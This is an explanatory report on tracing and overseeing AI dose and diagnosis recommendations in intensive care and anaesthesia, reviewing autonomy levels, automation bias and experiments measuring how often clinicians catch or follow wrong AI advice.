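# Tracing and overseeing AI recommendations in intensive care and anaesthesia

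## What does AI recommend at the bedside, and what does it mean to oversee and trace it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in intensive care and anaesthesia is software that turns a patient's data into a warning, a prediction, a suggested treatment or, in some devices, a change to the treatment itself. An intensive care unit (ICU) treats people whose organs are failing or may soon fail, using ventilators, drug infusions and continuous monitoring. Anaesthetists keep patients unconscious, free of pain and stable during surgery. Both specialties produce more measurements than one person can follow, which attracts developers, but rather little of the software has reached routine care. According to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a September 2026 review of precision medicine in critical care, most ICU models are still in development or validation.

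A hospital that does use such software needs human oversight, which means someone must be able to judge the advice and stop it when it is wrong. It also needs decision traceability, which means being able to establish, if needed weeks or years later, which AI output a clinician had available and what the clinician then did. How hard each is depends a good deal on how clinicians in intensive care and anaesthesia make decisions.

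### How clinicians decide

The ICU day is organised around the ward round. Hillmann, Schwarzkopf and colleagues surveyed 390 German units in 2017 (*Structure and concept of ICU rounds*, 2021). The main round typically lasted an hour and averaged 4.3 minutes per patient. In that time the team checked the chart, decided on treatment and usually visited the bed. An earlier survey they cite found a median of 15 minutes per patient in Canada. Residents (doctors in specialist training) and nurses nearly always attend. In almost half of the German units, residents worked three shifts on weekdays, so they handed over each patient's care three times a day.

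Doctors make most decisions between rounds. Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues (2026), in *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, shadowed five doctors in a German surgical ICU over 38 twelve-hour shifts and counted a median of 474 decisions per shift, or about one every 90 seconds. About 90% were small, such as stopping a routine drug. Five doctors in one unit are a weak basis for a general figure, and the team devised its own scale to grade decisions by importance. Still, the order of magnitude matters for any proposal that doctors carefully review each piece of AI advice.

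One example of this work is adjusting vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The doctor sets a target for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and the infusion needs frequent adjustment to maintain it. In *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, all 66 patients had a target in their notes, most often 65 mmHg, and the bedside nurse knew it in 62 cases. *Multi-complexity measures of heart rate variability and the effect of vasopressor titration* followed 95 patients with septic shock (sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously) and found a median of about 12 dose increases per 24 hours. In many units nurses make these adjustments, but their right to do so is disputed. *Nurse autonomy in the management of vasoactive drugs* cites two regional nursing councils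 in Brazil that reserve dose changes for physicians, as well as recent studies that treat them as ordinary nursing work.

Several people therefore contribute to the decision about a single dose. In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024), seven doctors and nurses interviewed at a Bristol hospital described double-checking decisions with colleagues and struggling to catch up on a long-stay patient after days away. They also relied on what they could see from the end of the bed, such as agitation or how ill someone looks, much of which never enters the computer. *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?* observed teams of six to ten people gathering information separately before the round, deciding together during it, and entering orders afterwards, so the time on the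 order is later than the time of the decision.

An operating theatre has none of this apparatus. One anaesthetist usually watches the monitor, chooses the drug, injects it and sees the effect. Blood pressure and heart function can shift within seconds (Dost, Turan and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology*), so a useful response has to come within seconds or minutes. Often there is no written order before the injection and no colleague with time to check one.

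### What the software puts out

AI output at the bedside comes in roughly five forms. The simplest is a risk score, such as the Hypotension Prediction Index, which anaesthetists use during surgery. It uses features of the arterial pressure waveform to estimate how likely mean arterial pressure is to fall below 65 mmHg in the next several minutes, but it does not recommend how to respond.

An alert adds a threshold and calls for someone's attention. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), one of the examples in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, searches the electronic health record (EHR, the hospital's digital record of a patient's care) for signs of sepsis and notifies clinicians when it finds them. Because somebody chose the threshold, the absence of an alert also provides, or seems to provide, information.

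Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce summaries, assessments and plans in ordinary prose. HospiMedica's *AI System Enables Real-Time Sepsis Quality Assessment and Improves Adherence* describes a tool used in an emergency department at UC San Diego Health. It checks patients' charts against SEP-1, an American quality measure for sepsis care that takes 63 steps to review manually. Department leaders check the result before the treating team receives feedback on the case. In a randomised trial reported by Clinical Trials Arena, 82.9% of physicians in the AI group met the measure, compared with 70.1% in the control group, but there was no significant effect on ICU admissions or deaths.

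A dose recommendation names a treatment and an amount. A closed-loop system measures a patient variable and adjusts the treatment itself to hold that variable at a target. *Personalized pulse wave propagation modeling to improve vasopressor dosing management* describes a closed-loop noradrenaline controller that researchers tried in a randomised study of 18 patients with severe brain injury. Closed-loop control need not involve machine learning, but it raises the same problem of supervision.

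### How the AI Clinician arrives at a dose

The best-known dose recommender in intensive care is the AI Clinician, which a team led by Matthieu Komorowski at Imperial College London published in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors use both treatments to support the circulation, but they differ widely over how much of each to give.

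The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the consequences of many actions to identify the one that tends to lead to the best eventual result in each situation. A program learning a board game can play millions of games and lose most of them, but nobody can let a program experiment on septic patients. The AI Clinician therefore learned from what doctors had done, using the records of about 17,000 admissions to the ICUs of one American teaching hospital.

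The team cut each record into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, among them vital signs, laboratory values and age. A clustering algorithm grouped similar blocks into 750 patient "states". Five bands of fluid dose and five of vasopressor dose gave 25 possible actions. For each state and action, the team estimated from the records how often patients moved on to each of the other states. Survival at 90 days counted as a reward and death as a penalty, on a scale from +100 to −100. The value of giving action *a* in state *s* is then, leaving aside a small discount for later rewards,

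Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients who moved from *s* to the next state *s′* after that action, and V(s′) is the value of *s′* if the best available action follows from there on.

As an invented example, suppose that after a low vasopressor dose, 70% of patients in one state move to a state valued at 60 and the other 30% move to a state valued at −20. The low dose then has a value of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−20) = 36. If a higher dose has a value of 45, the software recommends the higher dose. Because each state's value depends on the states that can follow it, the computer repeats the calculation until the choices stop changing. For a given patient, the software then finds the closest matching state and looks up the action with the highest value.

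Because the AI Clinician was built this way, each recommendation applies to a four-hour block. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) concede in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this is "quite coarse"; nurses may change a vasopressor dose several times in that period. The developers restricted the software to actions that doctors had taken fairly often. Even so, in 237 of the 750 states, the recommended action matched no more than 5% of the recorded decisions, and unusual advice is the hardest kind for a doctor to judge. The advice also comes without a reason. The team could show which variables mattered across all patients, but Komorowski and colleagues agree that this does not explain the advice for an individual.

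The evidence for the AI Clinician was retrospective. In a second, larger set of records, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations died least often. We would expect this pattern if the advice were good, but it could also arise if the patients who were hardest to treat received doses further from the recommended ones and were also more likely to die. Critics who tried to reproduce the work found that a policy of giving no drugs at all often scored better than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that such a policy can only be scored on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. This explains the odd result, but it also shows how much the score depends on which patients the method can use. The developers described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical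 device.

They then began a cautious sequence of tests. The Health Research Authority's summary of *AI Clinician XP1* describes a "shadow mode", in which the software runs on hospital data but the doctors on duty do not see its output. The next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would show recommendations at the bedside in four British ICUs, but only to doctors; later studies would include nurses. A 2026 copy of its registry entry still listed it as not yet enrolling. Other groups have built successors. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that one such model outperformed the treating doctors overall on past records, but not in some kinds of complex case. They then tested how 228 physicians handled its advice.

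### From advice to action

The AI Clinician recommends, and a doctor still has to write the order. Newer software can write the order too. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint from November 2026, sort clinical AI into five levels by how much it may do without a person. Applied to a noradrenaline infusion, the levels look like this:

| Level | Name | Example |
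|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The screen shows the risk of low blood pressure |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software suggests a dose and the doctor writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the order, which takes effect once a clinician approves it for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system changes the dose itself, within limits that clinicians have set |
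| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system manages blood pressure over time and adapts its approach as the patient changes |

The level applies to a particular task in a particular workflow, so the same software can be at A1 in one hospital and A2 in another.

Liu and Liu draw two boundaries. The action-enablement boundary lies between A1 and A2, where the system starts to prepare an order that the hospital's computers can carry out. Liu and Liu require explicit, informed approval of the individual case before the order is released. Crossing this boundary changes which choice takes effort, because at A1 the doctor must act to follow the advice, while at A2 accepting it may take one click and correcting it several. The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system acts without anyone approving the individual case at the time, and clinicians supervise by setting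 limits, watching and intervening.

Two other papers emphasise a similar distinction. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, separates drafting a set of orders for approval from placing an order autonomously, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical transition. Agreement among proposals is weak evidence, however. Liu and Liu say that independent studies still have to establish whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. They also regard greater autonomy as optional and consider A1 or A2 an acceptable level to stop at.

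### What oversight and traceability require

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, question, reject, correct or stop what an AI system advises or does. Hospitals and vendors often promise it with the phrase "human in the loop", which the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) calls "widely endorsed but poorly defined". *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* also finds that existing frameworks do not specify what level of review remains meaningful as systems gain autonomy.

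Oversight is difficult partly because of automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. It can lead to errors of commission, as when a doctor raises noradrenaline because the software wrongly recommended it, and errors of omission, as when a doctor misses a developing sepsis because no alert sounded. Errors of omission are harder to trace because they leave no wrong advice to find afterwards, so an investigator has to show that the system was running and gave no alert.

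Oversight is meaningful when the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. They need to know what the advice is based on and what it leaves out, including anything they can see for themselves at the bedside. They also need time to act before the treatment takes effect, whether during a round that allows a few minutes per patient or a fall in blood pressure that lasts seconds. Competence covers both the medicine and the ways this particular software tends to fail. Authority is the condition that hospital policies can most easily overlook. A nurse who sees that a recommended dose is wrong but may not change it has to find a doctor first. Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another, so even the most senior consultant cannot oversee a dose change that she hears about an hour later. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and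 Liu, 2026), which covers AI that acts physically on patients, recommends placing human control where intervention can still affect the outcome.

Decision traceability is the ability to establish afterwards which AI output was available, to whom and when, and what people then decided and did. It usually relies on an audit trail, a time-stamped record of events protected against later alteration. Who had which information, and when, affects how a decision should be judged. In the retrospective records, the AI Clinician could draw on some laboratory values that the treating doctors would not yet have had. An investigator who reads such a record without knowing when each value arrived will judge the doctors on information they lacked.

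Oversight needs traceability because patients pass from one clinician to another. A doctor who takes over at night can question a dose properly only if she can find out that it came from a recommendation, what data went into it, and whether a colleague has already rejected the same advice. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* uses the time-stamped record in this way, to hand a case to a named reviewer within a set response time. A unit also needs the record to find out, over months, whether its clinicians ever override the software (reject or change its recommendations) and whether they were right to do so.

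Traceability needs oversight because a log entry such as "accepted, 14:02" means little by itself. It records a clinical judgement only if the doctor had the evidence on screen and time to weigh it. If she clicked "accept" while clearing a queue of prompts during an emergency, the entry may still make her look responsible for a choice she had no fair chance to make.

A hospital can trace AI recommendations without overseeing them, or oversee them without tracing them. It can keep a complete log of advice that nobody examined, and an anaesthetist can reject a bad suggestion on a monitor that stores nothing. As systems gain autonomy, tracing can even improve while oversight declines. At A1, a team may discuss a recommendation thoroughly on the round, but the only record of it may be an order entered later. At A3, the device can log every change it makes to an infusion, to the second, while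 no person decides on any of them.

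## How often do intensive care doctors follow wrong AI advice?

A doctor who must approve a dose before the pump delivers it protects the patient only if she notices when the dose is wrong. How often she would notice is hard to measure, because for many ICU treatments, including fluid and noradrenaline in sepsis, nobody knows the right answer. Some researchers have therefore measured only how much AI advice changes a prescription, whether or not the advice was good. Others have inserted errors into the advice that nearly any specialist should recognise, or have studied diagnosis, where there is usually a correct answer. They used written cases and mannequins, because it would be unethical to deliberately give doctors bad advice about real patients.

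### How far advice moves a dose

The Imperial College London group behind the AI Clinician first measured how much AI advice changed doctors' prescriptions. For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recruited 86 ICU doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. On a computer, the doctors read the records of real septic patients from an American database and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, the first four for practice, and spent about 80 seconds on each.

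Every doctor went through all four arms of the experiment, with different patients in each. In the baseline arm, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the peer arm, they also saw the spread of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients. In the third arm, they saw the patient's data with the AI Clinician's recommended doses instead of other doctors' doses. In the fourth, they also saw a simple explanation of the AI's recommendation, which listed the five variables that counted most in matching the patient to one of the software's 750 states. Because different doctors saw the same patient in different arms, the team could compare their prescriptions patient by patient.

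| What the doctor saw besides the patient's data | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts are relative to the baseline arm, and vasopressor doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). Both AI arms differed significantly from baseline for both treatments, while the peer arm did not. For a patient on 0.10 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline, a shift of 0.05 is half the current dose. Adding an explanation to the AI recommendation had no measurable further effect. The doctors' attitude to AI and years of experience were at most weakly related to how close they came to the recommended dose.

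Extra information also changed how much the doctors' prescriptions varied. They varied more when the suggested dose was above the baseline average and less when it was below. A hospital that buys such software to make practice more uniform might therefore see more variation for some patients.

These results show that advice influences doctors, but not that it misleads them. The team had no set of correct answers to compare prescriptions against, so it could not tell helpful shifts from harmful ones. The averages also count changes in either direction. No doctor prescribed for the same patient both before and after seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show how far any one doctor changed their mind.

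For that, researchers use the weight of advice, a measure from the psychology of judgement:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor intends to run noradrenaline at 0.10 mcg/kg/min, the software recommends 0.30, and she settles on 0.15. The weight of advice is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.25, because she moved a quarter of the way towards the recommended dose. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

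Doctors can discount most of the advice and still make a serious error. If the software had recommended 0.90 and the doctor had again moved a quarter of the way, she would have ended at 0.30, three times the dose she first had in mind. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.25 may come from four doctors who each moved a little or from one who accepted the advice fully and three who did not move. When the advice equals the initial dose, the measure is undefined because its denominator is zero.

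### A simulated ward round with planted errors

Two years later, much the same team studied 38 ICU doctors in a simulation suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). A researcher played the bedside nurse. Each doctor assessed the patient and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, then saw the AI recommendation on a screen and prescribed again. Finally, each doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

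Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice. That made 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, but the doctors believed they came from a real system that had done well on past records and had not yet been tested prospectively. "Unsafe" meant an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper on the same experiment, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

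The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75 to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21 to 37%). They could clearly tell the two apart, but they would still have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead.

In their abstract, Festor and colleagues report a higher figure, with 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe advice. This includes cases where the doctor did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. The team assumed the senior would most likely have rejected the advice, which may be true, but nobody in the experiment played the senior. Doctors also wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials before they had seen any AI output, so some of the requests counted in the 92% probably had little to do with the advice. The rate of requests did rise to 57% after unsafe advice, compared with 36% after safe advice. The abstract compares the 92%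 with 29% for safe advice, but the 29% counts only outright stops. The 83% figure is the better measure of how often doctors themselves blocked a dangerous dose.

Doctors with under five years in intensive care stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and more senior doctors stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The published overall rate should lie between those two figures but doesn't, so one of the numbers is probably off by a case or so.) The groups differed much more in how often they wanted a second opinion, which was in 70% of trials for juniors and 28% for seniors. With those requests included, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe advice and seniors 91%. A good part of the protection for juniors therefore depends on someone being available to give a second opinion. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior doctors only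 when they have access to senior advice.

The experiment also tested whether a colleague could talk a doctor out of a decision. In one of the two unsafe scenarios, after the doctor had decided whether to stop the AI's recommendation, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change that decision. The decision stood in 36 of 38 cases. The other two doctors, both junior, had stopped the unsafe recommendation but then let it through. Hospitals tend to count bedside discussion as a safeguard, but here it led two doctors to reverse a correct decision. Two people are too few to give a useful rate.

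The prescriptions are more worrying than the stopping rates. Doctors changed their own dose of at least one of the two treatments in 46% of trials. After safe advice, the average change was 80 ml per hour for fluid and 0.01 mcg/kg/min for vasopressor; after unsafe advice, it was 40 ml per hour and 0.08 mcg/kg/min. Festor and colleagues describe the unsafe advice as less influential, which fits the fluid doses but hardly fits a vasopressor change eight times as large. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. If doctors move roughly the same fraction of the way towards either kind, an extreme recommendation will change the dose more, as in the invented example of 0.90. The doctors who moved most towards unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion, which offers some reassurance. Still, a doctor can refuse to let a machine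 give a dangerous dose and then move her own prescription part of the way towards it, and a hospital that counts only acceptances and rejections will miss that change.

### What these rates would mean for a unit

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe. No hospital would keep a system that gave unsafe advice that often, so the rates need to be applied to a more realistic mix. Suppose that a unit receives 1,000 recommendations, that 2% of them are unsafe (an invented figure), and that doctors behave exactly as they did in the simulation.

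| | Number | Stopped | Allowed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Safe recommendations | 980 | 284 | 696 |

If a share *p* of *N* recommendations is unsafe, doctors let through *N* × *p* × (1 − 0.83) unsafe ones and stop *N* × (1 − *p*) × 0.29 safe ones. For 1,000 recommendations, 2% of them unsafe, that gives 3.4 unsafe ones let through and 284.2 safe ones stopped.

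In the invented unit, about three of every 1,000 recommendations would be dangerous and get past the doctor, compared with 20 if nobody checked. Doctors would also stop many safe recommendations. In the simulation, roughly 63 of 107 stops (59%) were correct, but in the invented unit only about one in 18 would be. The doctors are equally good at telling safe from unsafe advice in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from bad advice being rarer in the invented unit.

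How much the 284 unnecessary stops matter depends on how the software's advice compares with the doctor's own plan. A stop wastes a little time if the two are equally good, but some patients lose a benefit if the software's advice is sometimes better. Developers build dose recommenders in the hope that they will sometimes improve on current practice, and advice that does so will often look odd. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the system may improve outcomes on average and occasionally be wrong, while the doctor has little to help her tell whether it is right in a particular case.

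Doctors would catch more errors by relying on senior colleagues. If every request for a second opinion led to the right answer, fewer than two of the 20 unsafe recommendations would go uncaught. But at the simulation's rate of 36%, doctors would also ask for about 350 opinions on patients whose advice was safe. Doctors asked nearly as often without any AI, so little of this work would be new. It is unclear whether a senior doctor who takes that many requests would look closely enough at the dozen or so that involve unsafe advice.

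The 83% might not stay constant either. A doctor who learns that 17 of every 18 of her stops were unnecessary has good reason to stop less often. An experiment with six patients per doctor cannot detect that kind of learning.

### Why the simulation may flatter doctors

The simulation removed most of the conditions that make AI advice hard to check. Festor and colleagues put no time pressure on the doctors and gave them about seven minutes per patient to make one decision about two treatments. On the German rounds that Hillmann and colleagues surveyed, a team had 4.3 minutes per patient for everything. The doctors in the simulation also wrote down the dose they would give before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with. On a real unit, the recommendation may already be on the screen when the doctor arrives.

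The doctors also had several reasons to be suspicious. Two of every six recommendations were dangerous, so a doctor who caught the first would be looking out for another. If only 2% were dangerous, she would see one in every 50 recommendations, perhaps weeks apart. The doctors knew that researchers were watching, and half of them wore working eye-tracking glasses that recorded where they looked. Most were recruited through convenience sampling or advertising at one London hospital trust, and about a fifth had some experience of AI research.

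The errors were deliberately extreme, and Festor and colleagues concede that their conservative definition of an unsafe dose may exaggerate how often doctors would stop bad advice. People also invented the recommendations, so the errors had no connection with how a real model fails. The sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested lost its advantage over the treating doctors in patients with abnormal results across several organ systems and in those whose plausible treatments differed widely. Severity of illness alone did not have this effect. A real system may therefore give its worst advice about the patients whose doctors are least sure what to do, and an experiment that plants a gross overdose in a textbook case does not test that situation.

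Other differences may make mistakes easier to catch in a real unit than in a simulation. A real patient, unlike a mannequin, responds to treatment over several hours, and their blood pressure may reveal a mistake in time to correct it. ICU doctors also seldom prescribe an hourly dose directly, and a nurse who adjusts the infusion to a target could notice the mistake too. On balance, 83% is probably nearer the top than the middle of what a busy unit would achieve, at least for errors less obvious than these, but nobody has measured it.

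### Wrong diagnoses that look reasonable

The most cited evidence that clinicians follow bad AI advice comes from outside the ICU. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised experiment in JAMA on diagnosing the causes of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Many patients with this condition need intensive care, but the 457 participants were hospitalist physicians (who look after patients on hospital wards), nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states.

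According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine written cases with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without AI and set a baseline. Six came with a model's predictions, and one with the opinion of an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a systematically biased model, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. The study randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with an explanation (226 people).

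The biased models had learned a false shortcut. Malcom and Smith report for the university, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that one model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap that marked the areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, these areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis; a heatmap might highlight low bone density, for example. The researchers thought this would reveal the bias.

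| Model shown | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73% | 73% |
| Standard model | about 76% (+2.9 points) | about 77% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | about 62% (−11.3 points) | about 64% (−9.1 points) |

The biased model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy much more than the standard model improved it, and the heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss. Most of the fall was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. In intensive care, this kind of error leads to unnecessary treatment, such as fluid removal for heart failure in a patient who does not have it.

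This imbalance matters when deciding whether to buy such a tool. If a model improves diagnoses by 2.9 points when it works well and worsens them by 11.3 points when it doesn't, it must work well in about 80% of cases for the gains to offset the losses. This rough calculation assumes that the two effects average out and that every diagnosis is equally important. But it suggests that a model can look useful in most cases and still make a hospital's diagnoses worse overall.

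Clinicians were already wrong in 27% of assessments without any AI, and they would have made some of their errors under the biased model anyway, so the 11-point fall in accuracy does not show how often they followed wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation in general practice, separates the errors physicians make after seeing wrong advice from those they would make anyway. Physicians who saw an incorrect AI diagnosis gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). In another arm, the software ran in the background and physicians never saw its output, yet they made the same error as the software in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the display's effect than the 57%, but with so few consultations it was not statistically significant.

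Other studies outside intensive care have mostly found similar results. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the evidence on diagnosis and found that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Sánchez adds that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

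### Whether the experiments conflict

In one study, ICU doctors stopped 83% of dangerous doses, while in another, hospital clinicians became markedly worse at diagnosis when the AI was biased. These findings seem hard to reconcile, but part of the gap comes from the studies' different measures. Festor and colleagues counted decisions to stop a machine, whereas the Michigan team measured the change in diagnostic accuracy from a baseline that was far from perfect.

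Another explanation is that gross dosing errors are easier to catch than plausible diagnostic errors. An ICU doctor knows the range of reasonable noradrenaline doses and can reject one far outside it without knowing how the software arrived at it. But pneumonia is a sensible diagnosis for a breathless 82-year-old, and often the right one. To reject it, the doctor has to work through the case again from the beginning, which is the work the software was meant to save.

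The two experiments alone cannot settle this, because they also differ in country, profession, setting and task. A late 2025 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues is more helpful because it kept the same specialty and sepsis decision but used the kind of error a real model makes. In it, 228 American critical care physicians chose a plan for the next four hours from a grid of 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment. Five experienced ICU doctors had rated every option beforehand without seeing the AI output. All six cases were deliberately difficult, and the physicians took a median of 106 seconds over each.

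The model did badly on these cases. A physician who always followed its single recommended treatment would have made the best choice 31.8% of the time. Physicians without AI did so 47.1% of the time, which suggests the cases were hard. When physicians saw the recommendation, they picked exactly that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had not seen it. Sivaraman and colleagues found no significant difference in this increase between good and poor advice, whereas doctors in the simulation suite had separated safe from unsafe advice very well on much the same clinical question. This favours the view that the plausibility of the error matters more than whether it concerns a dose or a diagnosis.

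Yet the poor advice did not make the physicians' decisions worse. Those who saw the recommended treatment made the best choice in 56.3% of decisions. This was well above the rate they would have achieved by always following the advice and somewhat above the unaided rate, though the second difference was not statistically significant. They often followed part of the plan and changed the rest, typically keeping the fluid recommendation and adjusting the vasopressor. When the advice was poor, these partly changed plans were far more likely to be the best option than plans that differed more from the recommendation. A few participants said the recommendation made them think again about the patient, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

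This is encouraging, but going partway towards a recommended plan helps only if the best treatment is close to it. If the advice is far off, going partway is still wrong, as with the tripled noradrenaline dose. Misplaced trust was plainer in another group in the same experiment, which saw only treatments to avoid. When the software wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The effect resembles an error of omission, since the patient misses a treatment that the doctor might otherwise have given.

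An earlier, smaller experiment also found partial acceptance. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 ICU clinicians to think aloud over four cases in which the AI Clinician's advice departed from common practice. The clinicians' decisions matched the advice on both fluid and vasopressor about 42% of the time, against 33% when they had not seen it, so most of the apparent agreement was present without the AI. Seven clinicians never let the advice affect a decision. Twelve did what the team calls negotiating, by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by agreeing with the plan but delaying part of it for a couple of hours.

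Their agreement with the usual choice of the senior doctors in the study also fell, from 63% without AI to 50% with it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from that choice, only six matched the AI's recommendation completely. The numbers are small and the differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that advice can push a clinician towards a third plan that the AI did not recommend and most colleagues would not have chosen. If recommendations were counted only as followed or rejected, nearly all of those decisions would count as rejections.

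Doctors may miss a plausible error even after they see the results of treatment. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with practising physicians and fictitious patients, again outside intensive care. An AI system wrongly classified each patient as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians treated one patient after another and saw the results. Both groups responded equally well, but the physicians still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong. In an ICU, too much noradrenaline will usually show on the monitor within minutes, but the effects of a fluid plan that is slightly worse than the alternative may show up only days later, after the patient has had dozens of other treatments.

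## Do explanations, training or prompts help clinicians catch AI errors?

Doctors can miss a plausible error even after they see how the patient responds, so developers and hospitals have looked for ways to make errors easier to notice beforehand. They can show the reasons for the advice on screen, train staff, attach a warning to doubtful advice, redesign the display, or ask doctors to commit to their own plan before the advice appears.

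Explanations, training and prompts are useful only if they help doctors tell good advice from bad. If they just make doctors more suspicious, doctors will reject more of the good advice too. In the Imperial simulation, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. A warning that raised those figures to 90% and 60% would prevent a few more dangerous doses but roughly double the unnecessary stops. Many experiments could not detect this trade-off. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, only 13 of which analysed correct and incorrect advice separately.

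### Explanations

An explanation should let the doctor check the software's advice. If it shows that the software recommends less noradrenaline because of a blood pressure reading she knows is false, she can ignore the advice. This works only if she looks at the explanation, especially when the advice is bad, and if the explanation contains something that reveals the error.

The Imperial group tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors in the simulation suite to test whether they looked at the AI's explanations (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). The AI screen showed the recommended doses and four explanations at once: examples from the training data, the difference in estimated value between treatments (the AI Clinician's Q values), mortality, and the variables that mattered most.

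Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze settles) per scenario, compared with 704 when it was safe. The team attributes the difference almost entirely to the recommended dose. But each of the four explanations drew 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, which together accounts for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly a third. The difference for the explanations could be due to chance, but the team calculated afterwards that it had too few doctors to detect a real one. The study therefore gives no good evidence that suspicious doctors turn to the explanations, but it does not rule it out.

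It shows more clearly that asking doctors what they find useful can mislead. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they looked at it. They gave the training examples only 1.4, yet looked at them about six times as much as their size on the screen would predict, a higher ratio than for any other explanation. They may have looked longer because the examples were confusing. Either way, a hospital that asks staff during a pilot whether they like the explanations will learn little about whether anyone uses them.

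Every doctor in that experiment saw explanations, so it cannot show how they would have done without them. The group's earlier prescribing experiment did compare doses with and without an explanation, and the explanation had no measurable effect. In the Michigan study of biased models, heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points of lost accuracy.

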